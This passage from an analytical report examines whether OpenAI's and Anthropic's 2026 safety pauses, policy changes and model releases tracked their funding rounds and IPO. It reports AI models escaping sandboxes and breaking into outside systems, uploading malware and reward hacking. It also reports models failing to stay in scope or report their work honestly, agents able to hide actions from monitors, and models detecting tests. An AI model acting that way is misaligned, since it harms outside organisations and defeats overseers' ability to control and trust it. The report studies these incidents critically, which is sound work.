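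Amodei wants laws that go further than the accord. They would require companies to assess the risks of models they use only internally, require testing by the government or independent organisations, and limit how far AI can improve itself without human involvement. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with such laws, although Anthropic uses its own terms of service to try to limit what it would have to pay.

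### Did policy changes follow the money?

Financing events were so frequent in 2026 that a policy change could easily fall near one by chance. About 58% of the days between 1 January and 3 December fell within 30 days of one of Anthropic's two funding rounds, its draft registration, its public prospectus or its first trading day. Three of the five policy versions that took effect in that period (60%) also fell within 30 days of one of these events, and one of those three strengthened the trust. The timing is therefore not evidence that financing determined when Anthropic changed its policy.

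Companies also prepare such changes for months, so the publication date may be a poor guide to when they decided. The table lists the main changes, with the nearest financing event and the best-fitting explanation for each.

| Change | Nearest financing event | Best-supported explanation | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause on competitors, April 2025 | $40bn round, 15 days earlier | Competition | Investors also wanted faster growth |
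| Anthropic's narrower security standard, May 2025 | Funding round, ten weeks earlier | An approaching release | Anthropic said the excluded threats did not justify the protection |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | $30bn round, 12 days earlier | Competition, and tests that gave unclear answers | The old rules were about to become costly |
| Anthropic restricts complete risk reports, July 2026 | Draft registration, five weeks earlier | Secrecy in a growing company | Preparation for the listing |
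| OpenAI announces a rewrite, August 2026 | Move of the IPO to 2027, about the same time | Better understanding after an incident | Two states supervise its safety promises |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November 2026 | IPO, 11 days earlier | Better understanding of self-improving AI | New cash made caution cheaper |

The May 2025 change shows how a release can put pressure on a policy. Version 2.2 narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by employees who had access to the systems that run the models. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model to need that standard. The company reasoned that the dangers in question would come mainly from many people misusing a model, not from a single theft. That may be correct, but Anthropic would have been more convincing if it had made the argument several months before the release.

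New legislation explains few of the changes. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and a company that must follow its framework has a reason to promise less in it. But Anthropic already had a separate document to comply with SB 53. Because that document met the legal requirements, the law may even have made it easier to turn the main policy into a statement of goals.

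Competition is harder to separate from financial pressure. Anthropic needs revenue averaging about $78 billion a year to meet its commitments through 2030, and a long pause could send customers to its competitors. A manager who says that Anthropic must not fall behind may be thinking of safety research, revenue or both. If Anthropic gained a clear lead, a manager who cared mainly about safety could accept a delay, while one who cared mainly about revenue would still want to release the next model.

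EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised in its October roadmap to publish a policy on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027. Anthropic also plans to begin training its next generation of models that month. If it publishes the policy before training begins, the new rules can still affect that training run.

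## Decisions to pause, delay or release models

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their work in 2026, although it is doubtful that their written policies required this. Both also released more capable models while raising money. These decisions are the most direct evidence of what labs do when safety conflicts with their commercial interests, but most of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies' own statements.

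### OpenAI's first training pause

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The tests took place in sandboxes, computing environments meant to have no route to outside systems. OpenAI says the models nevertheless reached the internet and broke into other organisations' systems, and that an unreleased research model was the main cause. The models' main target was Hugging Face.

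OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. This pause lasted two weeks and applied only to the latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

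Neither post names the person or committee that ordered the pause. OpenAI did not tell the public about it until 18 August, after it had ended.

On 25 July, Fortune (2026) reported that some AI safety experts outside OpenAI thought the models behind the attack may have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI's own policy required a temporary halt. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

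OpenAI evidently disagreed with the experts, since it later described a different model, Astra, as the first it had placed at that level. Whether the model in question had reached that level depends on how well protected Hugging Face was, and on whether an attack by many agents shows what one model can do. OpenAI had already promised to pause at that level, so the pause went beyond its obligations only if its own assessment was right.

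OpenAI says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing needed to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI takes in that much revenue in between one and just over three hours. Work on products for customers continued, so the pause did not directly reduce revenue.

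The permanent safeguards may cost more than the pause. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it monitors. If monitoring covered a fifth of OpenAI's computing, it would add about 4% to the company's annual computing costs, about as much as a two-week pause would cost even if it left every chip idle.

When OpenAI's new monitoring raises a highest-priority alarm, the company alerts its safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Employees can therefore halt a dangerous run without first persuading an executive that the delay is worth the money.

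OpenAI was under little pressure from a listing when it paused. It had raised $122 billion in March. In June, more than two weeks before the attack, the New York Times reported that the company was leaning towards a 2027 IPO (cited in Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, its next model. According to Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and began to release the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

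That was quick for the first model at OpenAI's highest danger level, although the company had been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests that used tricks to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one in 12 of these requests, which other safeguards then had to catch.

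OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. This restriction probably reduced its sales, because OpenAI saw defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a priority for its new chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic, according to Fortune (2026). The company also warned paying customers that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Limited access can also help with marketing by signalling to customers that a model is unusually capable, but a company that cared only about the next quarter's sales would have sold the full version more widely.

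### The September pause and the model OpenAI held back

OpenAI paused training again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press report published by the Los Angeles Times, links the decision to OpenAI's disclosure on 25 September that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. The company announced the pause within hours of the disclosure.

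OpenAI later gave a different trigger for the pause, saying that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. In The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says that training and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause therefore began on about 20 September, so the publicity of 25 September cannot have caused it. The account is plausible and precise, but it comes from OpenAI alone.

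OpenAI used the 11 days to have teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had exploited. When training resumed, the models no longer had internet access.

OpenAI seems to have judged for itself that it was safe to resume training. On 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had since patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. OpenAI announced the end of the pause on 23 October, more than three weeks after training had resumed.

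In late September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. The company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports.

Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of caution than either training pause, because OpenAI had already paid to develop the model and was asking investors for at least $30 billion. Delaying its best product could have made them less willing to invest. OpenAI's annualised revenue then barely grew for two months, although no one outside the company can tell how much the delay contributed.

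OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. A business that gives an agent access to its files wants one that respects its limits and reports truthfully on its work. Another incident during the funding round could have frightened investors. OpenAI still had other new products to sell, including a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol. In October it introduced GPT-6 to all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users, according to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*.

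The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. If the October plan was accurate, customers waited two to seven weeks longer for a new flagship. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists a price 20% below that of GPT-6 Astra and claims better results than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at a fraction of the cost. The funding round was still open at the time of the release, and Anthropic's shares began trading two days later.

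OpenAI also rates the new model as more dangerous. It is rated Critical for cybersecurity and is the first public OpenAI model rated High for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI expanded monitoring and tightened its filters in response. The short delay may have been long enough to fix the fault in GPT-6.1, but commercial pressure could equally have determined when the replacement was released.

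### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February, before any of the public incidents, the company discarded three days of training after a model had learned to get rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April, also before the incidents, it stopped changing its training environments (the sets of tasks and scoring software used in reinforcement learning) for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and repaired those before using them again.

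The same month, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped work on most new features. Anthropic accepted these delays in the weeks before its largest private funding round, which raised $65 billion in late May. But it published the details only on 31 August, when it needed to reassure the public about later failures.

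OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to search its own records. It found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests run with an outside partner. An error had left the test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

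By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed both kinds of evaluation and most of the training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already reported its own pause. Anthropic doesn't say how much its pause cost. Stopping outside evaluations probably cost little unless it delayed a release, but it left fewer outsiders checking the models for a time.

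Anthropic's pause was narrower than OpenAI's. In mid-August the company said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic was three months from its listing, while OpenAI had probably postponed its own until 2027. This contrast is consistent with the concern that a lab close to an IPO is less willing to pause.

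The incidents also differed, which may be enough to explain the companies' different responses. OpenAI's agents worked together and got past the barriers around them. Each of Anthropic's cases involved a single agent that already had internet access because of someone's mistake. A narrower response could have been reasonable even if Anthropic had no plans to list.

### Anthropic's releases before its listing

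In April Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos, to about 40 organisations because it could help hackers. Two months later the company released a public version, Claude Fable 5, which passes most risky requests to a weaker model. Financial Express' *What is Claude Fable 5?* puts its price at roughly twice that of the company's previous public model. The release came eight days after Anthropic announced its draft registration and three days before SpaceX's shares began trading.

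Anthropic said the safeguards had become strong enough over those months. More than 1,000 hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats the safeguards across many subjects. Chris Boehm, of the security company Zero Networks, thought the motive was partly competitive, though he did not claim to know how Anthropic had decided. "Being first to put a model like this in the market matters," he told Help Net Security (*Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, 2026).

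Anthropic made the decision without an important piece of evidence. Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer restrictions, uploaded malicious software to a public code library during one of the misconfigured tests. Anthropic says it regularly runs these tests before release, so the incident probably took place before June, but nobody at the company noticed until July. Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

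An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, also during a misconfigured test. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, the same month it raised $30 billion, and found the incident in August. There is no sign in either case that a manager overruled a warning. The company's records contained the evidence, but no one had looked at it. Anthropic also says Fable's cyber safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, which makes releasing Fable easier to defend than releasing Mythos 5.

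Anthropic continued to release models through the autumn. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, followed within days by Sonnet 5.5. By 10 November, the day it proposed a price range for its shares, Anthropic had also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic did not rush this last release. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design all tested the underlying model beforehand. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But the new models were more likely than earlier ones to suspect they were being tested, which weakens this evidence.

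Fable 5.2 also blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says its safeguards were as strong as before. If so, the drop came from blocking fewer harmless requests, which benefits customers and helps sales. To check the claim, an outsider would need to know how many dangerous requests each version let through, as well as how many it blocked.

The most serious dispute about the release concerns its effect on AI research. Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to models that could double the pace of AI progress, and the company decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross this threshold. Mowshowitz objects in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that, only days earlier, METR had estimated AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He accepts the company's decision on biological weapons and, tentatively, its view that the risk from misaligned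 behaviour remains low.

METR's estimate referred to a stronger internal model, and 1.9 is still below 2. Anthropic could therefore defend its decision, but the evidence did not justify much confidence in it. A different answer would have triggered stricter rules and been awkward to explain to investors nine days before trading began. Anthropic had a financial reason to prefer the answer it gave, though nothing public shows that this affected the people who assessed the model.

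### Meta and xAI

Meta delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's account of remarks by Mark Zuckerberg in September 2026. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to present Meta as careful without one. Meta could also rely on advertising revenue and was not preparing for a stock market listing. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Meta had also seen models escape sandboxes in internal tests.

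xAI does not appear to have announced any comparable pause around SpaceX's listing in June. It released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, as 9to5Mac reported, while OpenAI's largest training run was still on hold. The lack of an announcement does not prove that xAI never delayed anything, since OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed pauses only after they had begun or finished.

### Shortened tests and late reports

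The evidence that labs have cut safety work short is mostly older and often comes from anonymous sources. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI had compressed its safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. The company admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners. In April 2025 eight people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that testers now had days for work that had once taken months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

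The second report appeared less than two weeks after OpenAI announced its $40 billion funding round. Investors' expectations may have shortened the tests, but competition could have done so without them. Shorter tests are also not always worse if some of the work has been automated.

Late safety reports are easier to document because anyone can compare the dates. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and took about six weeks to publish its report. xAI had just raised $10 billion and Google did not need outside money, so a shortage of cash cannot be the only reason that labs publish late.

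Releases over staff objections are the hardest of these decisions to find. David Robinson and Tomek Korbak, two former OpenAI employees, criticised the company's safety practices, but neither publicly named a model that managers had released against specialists' advice. Naming one might require revealing confidential information, so the lack of named examples is only weak evidence that there were none.

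### The decisions beside the financing dates

The table lists the main decisions of 2026 alongside each company's financing position. The costs are rough judgements because no lab has published a full figure.

| Date (2026) | Decision | Trigger | Duration | Likely cost | Financing position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic freezes training environments and moves staff to security | Its own monitoring | About a month for the freeze | Moderate | Weeks before a $65bn round |
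| April | Anthropic withholds Mythos from the public | Hacking ability | Two months, until Fable 5 | High | Same round ahead |
| July | OpenAI pauses training | Attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Moderate | Listing probably moved to 2027 |
| August | Anthropic pauses riskier training | Its own incidents | Several weeks | Low to moderate | Three months before its IPO |
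| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra with restrictions | Critical rating | Release delayed by some weeks | Moderate | Shortly before it sought a private round |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training | Model reaches the internet | 11 days | Moderate | Seeking at least $30bn |
| Late September | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | About seven weeks, until GPT-6.2 | High | Seeking at least $30bn |
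| 10 November | Anthropic has released Fable 5.2 | None | No known delay | None | Nine days before its IPO |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | None | No known delay | None | Private round still open |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays training | Higher standards | At least six weeks | Low at first | 11 days after its IPO |

Anthropic's decisions alone might suggest that it became less cautious as the listing approached. It released a powerful model nine days before its shares began trading. Once it had the money, it announced a long delay, as the cash explanation predicts.

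However, Anthropic released models so often that one was quite likely to come out just before the listing. Between 9 June and 10 November it released six (Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2), or about one a month. At that pace, roughly a third of ten-day periods would contain a release.

OpenAI's decisions are evidence against the cash explanation. It paused training and held back a finished model while it was seeking money, when that explanation predicts the least caution. Altman told Fortune in September that OpenAI must be free to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". His decisions that month are consistent with this, although OpenAI was also recovering from an unusually bad summer.

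### Why these cases cannot settle the question

Nearly all the pauses from July to September followed incidents that the company had already disclosed or would probably have had to disclose. A lab may pause after such an incident because it fears further harm, because it wants to calm regulators and customers, or because its systems are too insecure to use, and the pause alone does not reveal which reason applied. Anthropic's changes in April are more informative because no public incident had forced the company to make them, but Anthropic is the only source for them.

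Outsiders also have no reliable way to tell how much a lab gave up. OpenAI's two-week pause might have delayed its next model by two weeks, or by less if engineers used the time for other work. Without internal schedules, outsiders cannot distinguish a real sacrifice from a delay that would have happened anyway. A company that wants credit for caution has an incentive to describe any delay as a major sacrifice.

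Outsiders may be unable to see the decisions that matter most. They can count the models that labs delayed, but not the ones that labs should have delayed and didn't. Anthropic did not know about the January incident when it released Opus 4.6, and the release would still look uneventful if the company had not searched its records again in August. Financial pressure could also leave labs with too few people to read test results before they decide whether to release a model, and pause and release dates would not show this.

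Outside investigators have so far concentrated on the models. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack on Hugging Face, and METR (2026) published the report on 26 August. They examined how the agents behaved, which bears on whether a pause was justified but not on how executives weighed its cost. Anthropic has since agreed to an eight-week METR investigation of its own incidents and will let employees share confidential information. Both investigations give outsiders a better view of the dangers, but neither examines whether revenue or a stock market listing affected decisions about pausing or releasing models.

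The Federal Trade Commission could ask that question. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, and Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The FTC can demand internal documents, such as messages and drafts from the first ten days of November, which could show whether anyone at Anthropic mentioned the IPO while deciding how to rate Mythos 5.2.
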